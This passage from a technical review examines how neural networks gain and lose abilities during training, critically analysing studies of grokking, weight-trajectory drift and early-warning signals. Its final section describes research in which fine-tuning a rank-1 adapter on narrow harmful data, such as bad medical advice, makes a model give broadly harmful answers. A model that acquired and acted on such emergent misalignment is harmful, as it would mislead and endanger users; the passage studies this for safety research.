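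Their secondary signal looks weaker. It is the exponent α of the power law that the unshuffled matrix's largest eigenvalues follow, and its ideal value is supposedly 2. During the decline, α fell from 2.9 to 1.1 on the digits but rose from 2.0 to 3.9 on modular addition.

Verma (2026) provides an independent check in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*. In a four-layer Transformer learning addition modulo 97, α fell from 2.07 to 1.39 by epoch 500, as the network began to grok. It was still low at epoch 20,000, when test accuracy had dropped to 46%, so an α below 2 did not predict when the collapse would come.

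Verma also found that weight decay doesn't reliably prevent a collapse. Of 20 runs at four decay strengths, four had lost their generalisation by epoch 20,000, and all four were among the 15 runs with the stronger settings (λ from 0.5 to 2). Five seeds per setting are too few to conclude that stronger decay makes collapse more likely.

These networks were trained with AdamW, a cross-entropy loss and strong weight decay, the conditions under which Barron and colleagues saw repeated slingshots. Some of the collapses may therefore be slingshots that happened close to the final measurement. Repeating the four runs with the corrected loss would be an easy way to test this.

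### In-context learning that fades

A network can also lose an ability because training finds a solution that fits the data better. In 2023, Singh and colleagues showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning, the ability to use examples in the prompt to answer a question about a new case, can appear during training and later fade.

They trained Transformers on sequences of labelled images, each ending with an image for the network to label. Each sequence also included a labelled example of the final image's class, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore label the final image correctly during training either by copying the label from the sequence or by recalling it from its weights.

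The test that distinguishes in-context learning from recall of memorised labels gives the classes new labels in the prompt, so only a network that uses the prompt can answer correctly. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Penalising large weights made in-context learning last longer.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), the same group examined the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning. They found that it is a hybrid, in which the network recalls a label from its weights but relies on that label also being in the prompt. The hybrid competes with in-context learning, but the two strategies share parts of their circuits. In this set-up, in-context learning could not develop quickly unless the slower hybrid was developing too.

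### Signs, recovery and remedies

The three kinds of loss differ in what an experimenter would notice and could do about them.

| | Does the training loss show it? | Does the network recover? | Does a change to training prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slingshot | Yes, as a spike | The training loss does; test accuracy can end up higher or lower | Yes, a corrected loss, or a larger ε when there is weight decay |
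| Late collapse | Hardly; training accuracy on digits was still 99.2% | Not on digits within 15,000 steps | Weight decay helped on digits, but four of Verma's runs collapsed despite it |
| Fading in-context learning | No, the loss keeps falling | Not to be expected while the replacement fits the data better | A penalty on large weights delays it, and different training data can prevent it |

None of these cases closely matches the mode-hopping in OLMo3-32B. A slingshot large enough to wipe out an ability should leave a visible spike in the training loss. The late collapse on digits came after hundreds of thousands of passes through the same 1,000 images, whereas language-model pre-training mostly uses new text. Fading in-context learning is closer, because two strategies compete while the loss falls smoothly. However, the balance between them shifts in one direction as training continues,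 but OLMo3-32B went back to the general rule within 20 billion tokens.

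## A slow drift in the weights with oscillation around it

One proposed explanation for repeated switching splits the path of the weights into a slow drift and a faster motion around it. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) applied this split to a small language model whose OOD accuracy rose and fell repeatedly while its validation loss went down.

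The study directly links repeated OOD swings to measured movement of the weights, which the mode-hopping experiments on OLMo3-32B did not do. However, it covers only two random seeds, and several of its main measurements would look much the same if the weights had moved at random.

### Two tasks in one model

The model had 51 million parameters in eight Transformer blocks and trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. In 10% of training sequences, a retrieval task replaced the story. Each of these sequences paired a codeword with a value, and the model had to produce the value when given the codeword. The OOD test used gaps between the pair and the question that were outside the training range.

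Training minimised a combined loss,

L = L_stories + λ·L_retrieval,

where λ is here the weight of the retrieval task, not the weight decay. Xu set λ to 2 at first and doubled it to 4 at step 4,000. The run used AdamW, lasted 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 200.

The validation loss on the stories fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2. Meanwhile, OOD accuracy swung between 0.40 and 0.78 with seed 42, and between 0.20 and 0.67 with seed 271. The swings died down after about step 7,000, and accuracy settled below 0.20, so the model lost most of the ability.

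With seed 42, accuracy peaked at step 1,800 and fell to a trough at step 2,000, the next checkpoint. The swings therefore began well before the change in λ, and they may have been faster than the checkpoint spacing could resolve.

### The backbone and the residual

Xu analysed the attention and feed-forward weights of each block separately, about 3.1 million at a time. Let θ(t) be a block's weights at checkpoint t. The displacement θ(t) − θ(0) is how far they have moved from their starting point. Xu looked for the single direction v that captures the largest share of the squared displacement, summed over all checkpoints. This is the first principal component, computed without subtracting the average displacement, and Xu calls it the backbone. The weights then split into

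θ(t) = θ(0) + a(t)v + r(t),

where the backbone coordinate a(t) is the distance moved along v, and the residual r(t) is the movement at right angles to it.

The backbone captured 78% to 81% of the squared displacement in every block, for both seeds. At the final checkpoint its share was 68% to 72%. The residual is still not small. If the total displacement has length 10 and 70% of its square lies along the backbone, the component along the backbone, a(t), is 8.4 and the residual has length 5.5.

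Xu likens the backbone to a slow manifold. In this account, the stories pull the weights steadily along the backbone while the two tasks compete in the transverse directions. One piece of evidence is that the correlation between OOD accuracy and the length of the residual was about +0.8 over the first 4,000 steps and about −0.76 after step 6,000.

These correlations are weaker evidence about the swings than they appear, because early in training the network moves away from its starting point and learns the retrieval task at the same time, so almost any measure of distance travelled would correlate with accuracy. After step 6,000, accuracy declined while the residual grew again. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next would remove these trends and show whether the swings themselves are correlated.

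Xu also measured the direction of each switch by subtracting the weights at a trough in OOD accuracy from those at the neighbouring peak. The cosine of the angle between this direction and the backbone was 0.20 to 0.25 for one seed and 0.28 to 0.31 for the other, so the backbone accounts for only 4% to 10% of the squared distance between the peak and trough weights. The directions also differed from switch to switch, with cosines below 0.08, and together they spanned at least ten dimensions.

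### A random walk has a backbone too

Principal component analysis can find a dominant direction in pure noise. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a point that takes independent random steps in a space with very many dimensions. Although the steps favour no direction, the first component explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance of the point's path. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions agreed closely with the formula.

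They subtracted the average position first, as is usual. Xu did not, and this raises the share further. Let the position after t steps be x(t) = ξ₁ + … + ξₜ, where each step ξ has length 1. Independent steps in millions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so the inner product of x(s) and x(t) counts the steps they have in common, which is min(s, t). With time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the principal components are the solutions of

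∫₀¹ min(s, t) f(s) ds = μf(t).

Differentiating twice gives μf″ = −f, with f(0) = 0 and f′(1) = 0. The solutions are f(t) = sin((k − ½)πt), with μₖ = 1/((k − ½)²π²), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The values of μ add up to ∫₀¹ t dt = ½, so the share of component k is

μₖ/½ = 8/((2k − 1)²π²).

The first component's share is 81%, the second's is 9% and the third's is 3%. The first is so large because every late position includes all the early steps, so the late positions all lie in a similar direction from the starting point.

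Xu also repeated the analysis after scaling every displacement to length 1, so that checkpoints far from the start would not dominate. In a random walk, x(t) has length √t, and min(s, t) becomes min(s, t)/√(st). Writing f(t) = h(t)/√t turns the equation into μh″ = −h/t, with h(0) = 0 and h′(1) = 0. The solution is

h(t) = √t · J₁(2√(t/μ)),

where J₁ is a Bessel function, and the condition at t = 1 requires J₀(2/√μ) = 0. The first two zeros of J₀ are 2.405 and 5.520. The values of μ now add up to 1, so the shares are 4/2.405², or 69%, and 4/5.520², or 13%. Xu's figures are 71% and 12%.

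The same reasoning applies to another result that Xu treats as central. Single-batch gradients overlapped with the backbone by only about 0.01, whereas the weight change over 200 steps overlapped with it by 0.20 to 0.34 early in training. Xu attributes the difference to AdamW. Momentum accumulates a weak but persistent bias in the gradients, and dividing by √v̂ shrinks updates to weights with erratic gradients.

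A large gap between the overlaps for one step and for 200 doesn't prove a persistent bias, because a random walk with no bias produces a similar gap. The walk's first component is a weighted sum of its own steps, so each step overlaps with it. In a walk of 50 steps, an early step has an overlap of √(2/50), or 0.20. If each of those steps is made up of 200 smaller ones, a single small step has an overlap of √(2/10,000), or 0.014. The comparison isn't exact, because Xu used gradients computed on sampled batches, not the steps the optimiser had taken.

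| Measurement | Random walk | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 81% | 78–81% |
| First two shares, displacements scaled to length 1 | 69%, 13% | 71%, 12% |
| Overlap of early 200-step changes with the first component | 0.20 | 0.20–0.34 |
| Backbone coordinate | Grows smoothly | Described as growing steadily |
| Overlap between early and late backbones | 0 or about 0.7, depending on the reference point | 0.32 |
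| Direction of movement along the backbone | Never reverses | Reverses around step 5,000 |

A random walk would also produce the pattern seen in the switching directions. In a random walk, the difference between neighbouring checkpoints is also about 96% transverse, and differences from separate parts of the path are at right angles to one another. Connecting transverse motion with switching would require comparing the switching directions with the differences between checkpoints that have the same OOD accuracy.

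Xu's run differed from a simple random walk because the learning rate rose for 1,500 steps and then fell, and weight decay was strong. The close agreement in the first two rows of the table is therefore partly a coincidence. The comparison shows only that shares of this size can arise without a preferred direction.

The weights of real networks can drift slowly during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also followed ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, through 150,000 training steps. The principal components of its weight trajectory resembled those of a random walk, except that the first was much larger, especially near the end of training. A random walk with a steady drift has this pattern, because the first component captures the drift and the others still behave like those of a random walk. In Xu's model, the first component is not unusually large compared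 with that of a random walk.

### A turn in the path

The last two rows of the table are better evidence that something other than random wandering took place.

Xu's backbones for the early and late parts of training had an overlap of 0.32, which corresponds to a rotation of about 71 degrees. This doesn't match what a random walk with steps of constant size should give, whether the backbones are measured from the initial weights or each from the start of its own part of training. In the first case the overlap should be about 0.7, because the late positions still include the early steps, and in the second it should be close to zero.

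Xu gives two accounts of how stable the backbone is. In one, the direction found in each window of ten checkpoints has an average overlap of at least 0.997 with the overall backbone, which Xu describes as essentially fixed. In the other, the direction turns by 71 degrees, though smoothly, with an average overlap of 0.80 between neighbouring windows. The 0.80 overlap is weak evidence of smoothness, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten checkpoints. A pure random walk would give about 0.88 if displacements were measured from the start of each window.

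The reversal is also hard to reconcile with a steady drift. The movement along the backbone between two checkpoints is a(t) − a(t − 200). In a random walk, its expected value is proportional to cos(πt/2), with t again scaled to run from 0 to 1, so it shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. In Xu's model, the sign flipped at about step 5,200 for one seed and 5,000 for the other. The weights therefore began to move back along the backbone, and a(t) can't have grown throughout training, as Xu states elsewhere.

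Both changes came soon after Xu doubled λ, and the rotation was concentrated between steps 4,000 and 6,000. Doubling λ changes the loss and therefore its gradient, which may have caused the rotation. A run with a constant λ would show whether the weights rotate without this intervention.

Weight decay could also have contributed to the reversal. Xu used a decay of 0.5 with a peak learning rate of 0.001. Between steps 5,000 and 10,000, decay alone would roughly halve every weight, which could undo part of what the network had built up earlier.

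### Replacing AdamW

To test whether AdamW creates the backbone, Xu trained the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks Adam's separate scaling for each weight. Xu compared the geometry over steps 600 to 2,000 and the results over 4,000 steps.

| Optimiser | Validation loss | Best OOD accuracy | Share of the first component | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.59 | 0.433 | 61.5% | 113.7 |
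| SGD | 8.12 | 0.000 | 100% | 40.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.10 | 0.015 | 100% | 54.2 |

With SGD, 100% of the path's squared displacement lies along one direction, so the path is more one-dimensional than AdamW's. Xu concludes that the structure disappears without AdamW, but only the transverse motion does. The SGD runs also learned far too little to show any switching, so we can't tell from them whether switching needs AdamW.

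The SGD paths were probably so straight because weight decay pulls the weights directly towards zero. If the 25 million weights in the analysis were initialised with GPT-2's usual standard deviation of 0.02, their initial norm was about 0.02 × √25,000,000 = 100. In the run without momentum, decay alone would then have moved them about 40 units between steps 600 and 2,000, and Xu measured 40.2.

With momentum, Xu used a learning rate ten times as high and a penalty a tenth as strong. Those two changes cancel out, but momentum multiplies the effect of the penalty by ten, so the weights shrink ten times as fast. Their norm would be about 55 by step 600 and almost zero by step 2,000. The weights would therefore move about 55 units between those steps, close to the 54.2 that Xu measured. A model that loses nearly all of its attention and feed-forward weights could hardly retrieve a codeword.

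A further SGD run, with decay applied directly to the weights, shrank them at the same rate and performed almost identically. These runs therefore mainly show what happens when weight decay overwhelms learning. The AdamW run had the same rate of decay as SGD without momentum. If the gradients didn't counteract it, decay would account for about 40 of the AdamW run's 114 units of distance, or an eighth of the squared distance, so some of the drift under AdamW may just be shrinkage from weight decay.

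The more informative test kept Adam and changed β₂, which controls how long past squared gradients affect the step size. As β₂ fell from 0.99 to 0.80, the first component's share dropped from 69% to 64% and the best OOD accuracy from 0.95 to 0.68. At β₂ = 0 they were 52.5% and 0.005, but this setting is a poor comparison because Adam then divides the momentum by the size of the current gradient alone. A weight whose current gradient is close to zero therefore takes a very large step, and the total drift was about 2,000 times as large as usual.

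Two inconsistencies also make the numbers hard to interpret. In the β₂ test, the AdamW run at the standard value of 0.95 reaches a best OOD accuracy of 0.939. The AdamW run in the SGD comparison has the same β₂ and seemingly the same settings, but its best accuracy is 0.433. This gap is larger than the swings the study was meant to explain. Xu also reports that 19 components are needed to capture 99% of AdamW's movement between steps 600 and 2,000, but at the stated spacing of 200 steps, this window has only eight checkpoints, which can yield at most eight components.

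### Reheating the finished model

Xu also tested whether the finished model could regain the lost ability. Xu took the final checkpoint with seed 42, which had an OOD accuracy of 0.16, and trained it for another 2,000 steps with a fresh optimiser, λ = 4 and a raised learning rate that then fell.

| Starting learning rate | Highest OOD accuracy | Step of the peak | Accuracy after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
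| 0.001 | 0.71 | 900 | 0.22 |
| 0.0006 | 0.78 | 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 0.0003 | 0.58 | 1,500 | 0.42 |

The best of these peaks slightly exceeded the highest accuracy in the original run. Xu reports that a(t) hardly changed and that most of the movement was transverse. Xu takes this to mean that the retrieval solution still existed near the end of training but was no longer stable.

The model may instead have learned the task again, since the reheated training still included retrieval sequences. The original run took 1,800 steps to reach its first peak, but the learning rate was still rising for the first 1,500, so reaching a peak after 1,000 steps isn't clearly faster. Reheating a model trained only on stories would show how much of the recovery depends on earlier training. With seed 271, the peaks were also much lower, at 0.36 to 0.42.

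Xu explains the later decline by rising curvature along the backbone, which would pull the model back to its old position once the learning rate fell. Xu estimates this curvature as the average squared gradient along the backbone over 32 batches. The estimate grew more than 3,000-fold with seed 42, but only about 50-fold with seed 271. Its ratio to the average for random directions peaked soon after the change in λ, at 12 and 41 for the two seeds.

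In both the original and the reheated runs, OOD accuracy fell as the learning rate fell, and the lowest starting rate kept the most accuracy at the end. Holding the learning rate constant after the peak would show whether its decline causes the loss.

### Merged checkpoints on a line

Evidence for a slow drift in larger models comes from averaging checkpoints. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. Late in training, they averaged the weights of the latest eight checkpoints, 500 steps apart for the smaller GPT-2 models, and repeated this each time they saved a new checkpoint.

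More than 94% of the variance among five successive checkpoint averages lay along one direction, while the original checkpoints were much more scattered. Even among 16 successive averages in the smallest model, one direction explained more than 80% of the variance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that averaging removes the bouncing between the slopes of the river valley and reveals a nearly straight path along the river.

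They considered whether the smoothing itself might create the line, and rejected this by arguing that averaging a random walk shrinks the cloud of points without changing its shape. That would be true of independent points, but the positions on a random walk are not independent. Two successive averages also share seven of their eight checkpoints. If Aⱼ is the average that ends at checkpoint j, then

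Aⱼ₊₁ − Aⱼ = (xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ₋₇)/8,

which is an eighth of the sum of the last eight steps. The next difference contains seven of the same steps, so in a random walk the overlap between successive differences is 7/8. The averaged path therefore looks almost straight.

The first principal component explains about 96% of the variance in five successive averages of a random walk, compared with 65% for five of the original positions. For 16 averages it explains about 84%. These figures are as high as those of Zhou and colleagues, so the line alone doesn't establish a steady drift. It does show that the weights weren't just bouncing independently around a fixed point, because averages of such positions would give only about 65%.

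The loss measurements are more convincing. Along the line between two neighbouring checkpoints, the loss dipped in the middle, as in the earlier river-valley measurements, but between two successive averages it fell steadily. The team extended the line past the latest average and chose the point with the lowest validation loss. This reached a lower loss than averaging alone in five models and in a GPT-2 model trained with the optimiser Muon. A pure random walk would not explain why the loss keeps falling in the direction of recent movement.

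The gains on benchmarks are less certain. For Pythia-12B, a public language model, extending the line raised average accuracy on four tests from 57.07% to 57.47%. The team chose how far to extend it using the same average, so part of the gain may come from picking the best of several points. They did not include tests where a shallow pattern and a general rule give different answers.

### Wandering weights in large models

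Another way to tell a drift from a random walk is to measure how the squared distance between two checkpoints grows with k, the number of steps between them. It grows in proportion to kᶜ, where c is 2 for a straight drift, 1 for a random walk, and close to 0 for bouncing around a fixed point.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) made this measurement for Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, c was close to 1 for the weights, so they spread like a random walk. The team also computed the probability each checkpoint gave to nearly 10,000 texts. For these outputs c was much smaller, so the models' predictions changed comparatively little while the weights kept moving.

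Those texts resembled the training data, where the loss constrains the predictions. As in the two-weight model, the same movement could change the output much more on unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has yet measured c for the outputs on prompts in which a pattern conflicts with a rule.

A drift with motion around it could explain switching as follows. Let m be the margin on a test question and ∇m its slope with respect to the weights. For small displacements,

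m(t) ≈ m(0) + a(t)(v·∇m) + r(t)·∇m.

The drift changes the second term slowly, and the transverse motion makes the third term fluctuate. If the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the slow part of the margin is 0.05, the total margin is negative about 11% of the time, and the model's answer keeps switching. Once the drift has raised the slow part to 0.20, the switching practically stops.

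This would also explain why OLMo3-32B doesn't switch on every dataset at once. If the transverse motion is equally strong in all directions, the correlation between two margins equals the cosine of the angle between their slopes. The correlation of 0.43 between the two film-review datasets would then correspond to an angle of about 64 degrees. Datasets with unrelated slopes would switch independently, even though the same motion of the weights drives them all.

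The account is compatible with both of the optimisation tests that Wen and colleagues ran on OLMo3-32B. In many directions, a weak force pulls the weights back while noise pushes them away:

x(t + 1) = (1 − α)x(t) + noise.

After k steps, a fraction (1 − α)ᵏ of the original displacement remains. If α is 0.001, one step changes x by about 4% of its usual range, which fits the finding that a single step hardly changed the answers. But after the 2,384 steps between two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, 9% of the original displacement remains, so the model can be in a very different position.

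Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that averaging checkpoints gets closer to the centre of this motion only when the average covers many more steps than 1/α. In a direction where weight decay is the only restoring force, α equals the learning rate times the decay. Assuming a typical decay of 0.1, α was about 0.000044 for OLMo3-32B at 2.17 trillion tokens, which makes 1/α about 23,000 steps, or 190 billion tokens. The five checkpoints that Wen and colleagues merged were 20 billion tokens apart and spanned only 80 billion, so the switches that remained after merging don't rule out slow wandering.

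A sharper test would be to train several copies from one checkpoint, each at a different constant learning rate. If the random part of each step and α are both proportional to the learning rate η, the standard deviation of x is proportional to √η, so reducing the learning rate to a quarter should halve the fluctuations. By 4.5 trillion tokens, OLMo3-32B's learning rate had fallen by less than this, which should have reduced the fluctuations only to a little over half their earlier size. The visible differences between later checkpoints are therefore still consistent with this account.

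To test which part of the weight change causes the collapse at 2.19 trillion tokens, one could adapt the earlier test for flat and steep directions, replacing the flat part with the drift, estimated from checkpoints well before and after the collapse. Adding the drift and transverse parts of the change separately to the 2.17-trillion checkpoint would show which one makes it fail the arithmetic test. The control would be a transverse change of the same size, taken from two neighbouring checkpoints that both pass. If the control caused the same collapse, the model would be fragile at that point, whereas if only the transverse change from the real collapse did, its particular direction would matter.

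## Weight measurements that change before or during a shift

Accuracy shows a shift only after it has happened. A measurement of the weights could give earlier warning if it changed before the behaviour did, and only in runs where a shift followed. It would be evidence about causes only if changing the measured quantity also changed the outcome. Few of the measurements proposed so far have passed all these tests.

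### The order of two gradient steps

Take two batches of training examples, A and B. A gradient step on A followed by one on B leads to weights θ_AB, and the opposite order leads to θ_BA. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures how far apart these two endpoints are. This "commutator defect" is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖·‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point and η is the step size. For small steps, D is approximately

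‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖·‖g_B‖),

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the loss on each batch. If the surface has no curvature, the order of the steps makes no difference and D is zero. Xu therefore uses D as a measure of curvature that doesn't require computing a Hessian.

However, D also depends on the size of the gradients and on how much the batches disagree. Suppose there is one weight, x, and that the loss is ½x² on batch A and ½(x − 0.1)² on batch B. The curvature is 1 everywhere. The top of the fraction is always 0.1, so

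D = 0.1/(|x|·|x − 0.1|).

D is about 0.001 at x = 10 and 0.11 at x = 1, so moving towards the minimum raises it 110-fold without any change in curvature. With a cross-entropy loss, the curvature usually shrinks along with the gradients, so the effect may be smaller in Xu's networks. Plotting the distance between the endpoints separately from the gradient sizes would show where the rise comes from.

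Xu trained two-layer Transformers on six operations modulo 97, with strong weight decay. The models grokked four of the operations, including addition and multiplication. The alarm went off when D exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs on these four operations, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. The average lead was 1,117 steps, in runs that took about 2,700 steps to grok.

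The alarm also went off in runs that did not grok. On the other two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, D rose to 30 to 50 times its early value, but test accuracy never passed 78%. Guessing would give about 1%, so some of these networks may have partly generalised. In the runs that grokked, D eventually rose at least 513-fold, but the two groups' curves overlapped early in training. Xu also reports a comparable rise in networks that were trained on the four learnable operations without weight decay and did not generalise.

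The alarm's lead over grokking was longer in slower runs. At the lowest learning rate, the alarm came about 128,000 steps before grokking, which happened at about step 136,000. Xu fitted a power law in which the lead grows as the grokking time to the power 1.27, and interprets an exponent above 1 as a sign that the signal becomes more predictive in slow runs. But an alarm that always went off at step 1,500 would also give an exponent above 1. Its lead would be 1,500 steps in a run that grokked at step 3,000 and 28,500 in one that grokked at step 30,000, an exponent of 1.28. A long lead mainly shows that the alarm comes early, and a very early alarm is little help in predicting when the network will grok.

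Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, repeated the measurement on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and reports the nesting depth at each position. D rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and did not detectably rise in the twelfth. It also rose before grokking in nearly all the Dyck runs.

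Three Dyck runs at the same learning rate show how little the timing of the alarm can reveal:

| Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | Step 44,000 |
| Step 9,000 | Step 32,000 |
| Step 13,500 | Step 29,000 |

The earliest alarm came in the slowest run. At ten times the learning rate, all three alarms came at step 200, while the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

The highest learning rate produced a pattern closer to mode-hopping. Test accuracy on the Dyck task crossed 98% between 80 and 87 times in each run. One run first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but did not stay above it for three measurements in a row until step 11,900. Xu therefore counts the alarm as 11,000 steps early, although it came no earlier than the first checkpoint above 98%.

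### Suppressing and boosting the signal

Xu also tried to change the outcome. For modular arithmetic, Xu first found the 16 directions that captured most of the weights' earlier movement, as in the backbone analysis. In a new run, from step 500 onwards, Xu then reduced the part of the gradient outside those directions:

g → g∥ + (1 − s)g⊥.

Here g∥ is the part of the gradient inside the 16 directions, g⊥ is the rest, and s is the strength of the suppression. At s = 0.75, grokking came 600 to 800 steps later. At s = 1, none of the 12 runs grokked.

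As a control, Xu used 16 random directions, which changed the grokking time by less than 50 steps at intermediate strengths. This control is weaker than it seems, because at those strengths it is nearly the same as ordinary training. In a network with 290,000 weights, 16 random directions contain about 0.006% of a typical gradient's squared length, so the operation multiplies almost the whole gradient by 1 − s. Adam's rescaling cancels that constant factor. At s = 1, where nothing remains to rescale, the random directions also prevented grokking.

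The full suppression shows that the network has to move outside the 16 directions. Xu describes it in places as evidence that grokking needs motion along those directions, but the experiment left that motion intact. The experiment also doesn't isolate the role of the commutator defect, because removing nearly all of the gradient can stop a network from learning for many reasons.

To boost the signal, Xu pushed the weights along θ_AB − θ_BA every 50 steps, with pushes 50 to 500 times as large as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs grokked after about 3,200 steps, whether the pushes followed this direction or a random one. Xu reports in the follow-up that the other two tasks responded differently.

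| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 3,200 steps | 9,500–17,500 steps | About 2,900 steps |
| Push along θ_AB − θ_BA | No effect | Did not grok in the time allowed | About 1,500 steps |
| Noise at right angles to the gradient | No effect | About 8,500 steps | About 40% faster |
| Full removal of the gradient outside the learned directions | Did not grok | About 28,500 steps | About 4,500 steps |

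With added noise, the SCAN run took 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 for the fastest ordinary run. That is an improvement of 11%, though Xu describes it as 32%, and it is small compared with the differences between ordinary runs. The gain on Dyck is larger, at 1,400 steps, but it is also within the usual range, since other seeds at the same learning rate needed 4,400 and 7,500 steps. More seeds per condition would show whether boosting helps.

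The claim that the curvature lies outside the directions in which the network learns is also questionable. Xu found that θ_AB − θ_BA was almost exactly at right angles to the subspace containing most of the weights' movement, but nearly any vector would be in a space of 290,000 dimensions. That subspace contained 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of θ_AB − θ_BA as random subspaces of the same size did. The vector therefore leans slightly towards the learned directions, although Xu's abstract presents this ratio as further evidence that it lies outside them.

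### The gap between recent update directions

A second signal comes from comparing recent changes in the weights with one another. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, stacks the last few weight changes, typically ten, as the rows of a matrix. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on measure how much movement there was along each of the matrix's main directions. If all ten changes point the same way, σ₁ is large and the others are zero. For grokking, Xu tracks the gap

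g₂₃ = σ₂² − σ₃².

As the gap closes, a small change to the matrix can turn the directions on either side of it much further. For example, if a matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the zeros to 0.01 turns its main direction by only 0.6 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1.01 and 1, the same change turns it by 32 degrees.

In 12 modular-arithmetic runs, g₂₃ fell by a factor of 15 to 110 (40 on average) before grokking. Across all tasks, all 24 runs with weight decay grokked, but only one of the 24 without it did. According to Xu, the gap changed before every case of grokking.

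The 24-of-24 result cannot separate the effect of the gap from that of weight decay, because all the runs with weight decay grokked. A fairer test would measure the gap on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, which failed to grok even with weight decay. The exceptional run without weight decay, which learned a² + b² very late, at about step 41,700, is more informative because it was the only one of the 12 modular-arithmetic controls in which the gap fell. This suggests the gap doesn't simply track weight decay, though the evidence is from a single run.

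On SCAN and the Dyck task, the gap also shrank in the runs that never grokked. Xu distinguishes the gradual decline in those runs from the sharper one around grokking, but someone watching a run in progress would need a rule for telling the two apart.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. If every weight change becomes 6.3 times smaller and keeps its direction, g₂₃ falls 40-fold, because it is a difference of squares. A ratio such as σ₂/σ₃ would not have this problem, and Xu does use ratios elsewhere. For the TinyStories model from the previous section, the ratio correlated most strongly with the validation loss from about five windows earlier. Measured this way, the gap in that model followed the change in loss, so it could not have warned of it.

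Some of the results use the singular values of weight matrices instead of recent changes to the weights. On the Dyck task, the two largest singular values of one attention matrix were almost equal when the network grokked, and later differed by a factor of more than 1,700. In modular arithmetic, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues closed before grokking. Xu's theory allows a gap to open or close, which makes it harder to falsify.

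In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) split AdamW's updates into their gradient and weight-decay parts and measured each part's share of the movement along the main direction in which the weights had recently moved. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98% of this movement on the Dyck task and 89% on SCAN. At grokking, its share fell to 5% on Dyck and 0.2% on SCAN, and both parts pushed the same way. On Dyck, however, the gradient's share was back at 87% late in training.

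Xu found this alignment in every run that grokked and in none of the controls. But the controls had no weight decay, so the gradient had no decay part to align with. Xu calls this evidence correlational. The paper also gives the earlier result as 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and none of 24 without, leaving out the exceptional run.

In the same experiments, removing the two main directions from the attention weights greatly reduced accuracy, but a small push along the first one changed almost nothing. Weight decay may explain this apparent contradiction. It pulls the weights straight towards zero, so if it dominates the first direction, removing that direction removes much of the weight vector itself. A small push would then only make the weights slightly larger or smaller, which matters little in a network with normalisation layers.

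The Dyck network kept generalising when weight decay was turned off after grokking. Its weight norm grew from about 15 to 40, but its test accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 98.2% when weight decay stayed on.

All of these results on commutators and gaps come from one author's series of papers, and several of the papers reuse the same runs.

### A fine-tuning update that turns

Fine-tuning offers a simpler object to measure, because an experimenter can confine the change in the weights to a few directions. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices. With rank 1, the layer computes

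Wx + s·b(a·x),

where x is the input, a and b are the two trained vectors and s is a fixed scale. The number a·x determines how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and b is the direction it adds to the layer's output. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Training usually starts with b at zero, so that the adapter initially changes nothing.

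Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training a single rank-1 adapter on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, is enough to produce the broad harmful behaviour described earlier. During training, the adapter's vector b abruptly changed direction at about the time the gradient's size peaked. When the team scaled up the adapter's effect, harmful answers to unrelated questions also appeared suddenly around this point in training.

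The vector b can turn abruptly without a sudden large update. Suppose b has grown to length 1 in one direction, and training then starts adding 1 unit per step at right angles to it. After ten steps, b has turned by 84 degrees. If b had already grown to length 10, the same ten steps would turn it by only 45 degrees. Some of the abruptness may therefore come from the turn happening early in training, when b is still short.

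The need to multiply the adapter's effect also fits the earlier argument about margins and thresholds. Suppose the model starts giving harmful answers once the adapter contributes 5 units along a certain direction. If b has turned fully into that direction but is only 2 units long, ordinary testing finds no harmful answers. Tripling the adapter's effect raises its contribution to 6 units, which is past the threshold. Without the tripling, the behaviour changes only after b has grown further, so the rotation should come first.

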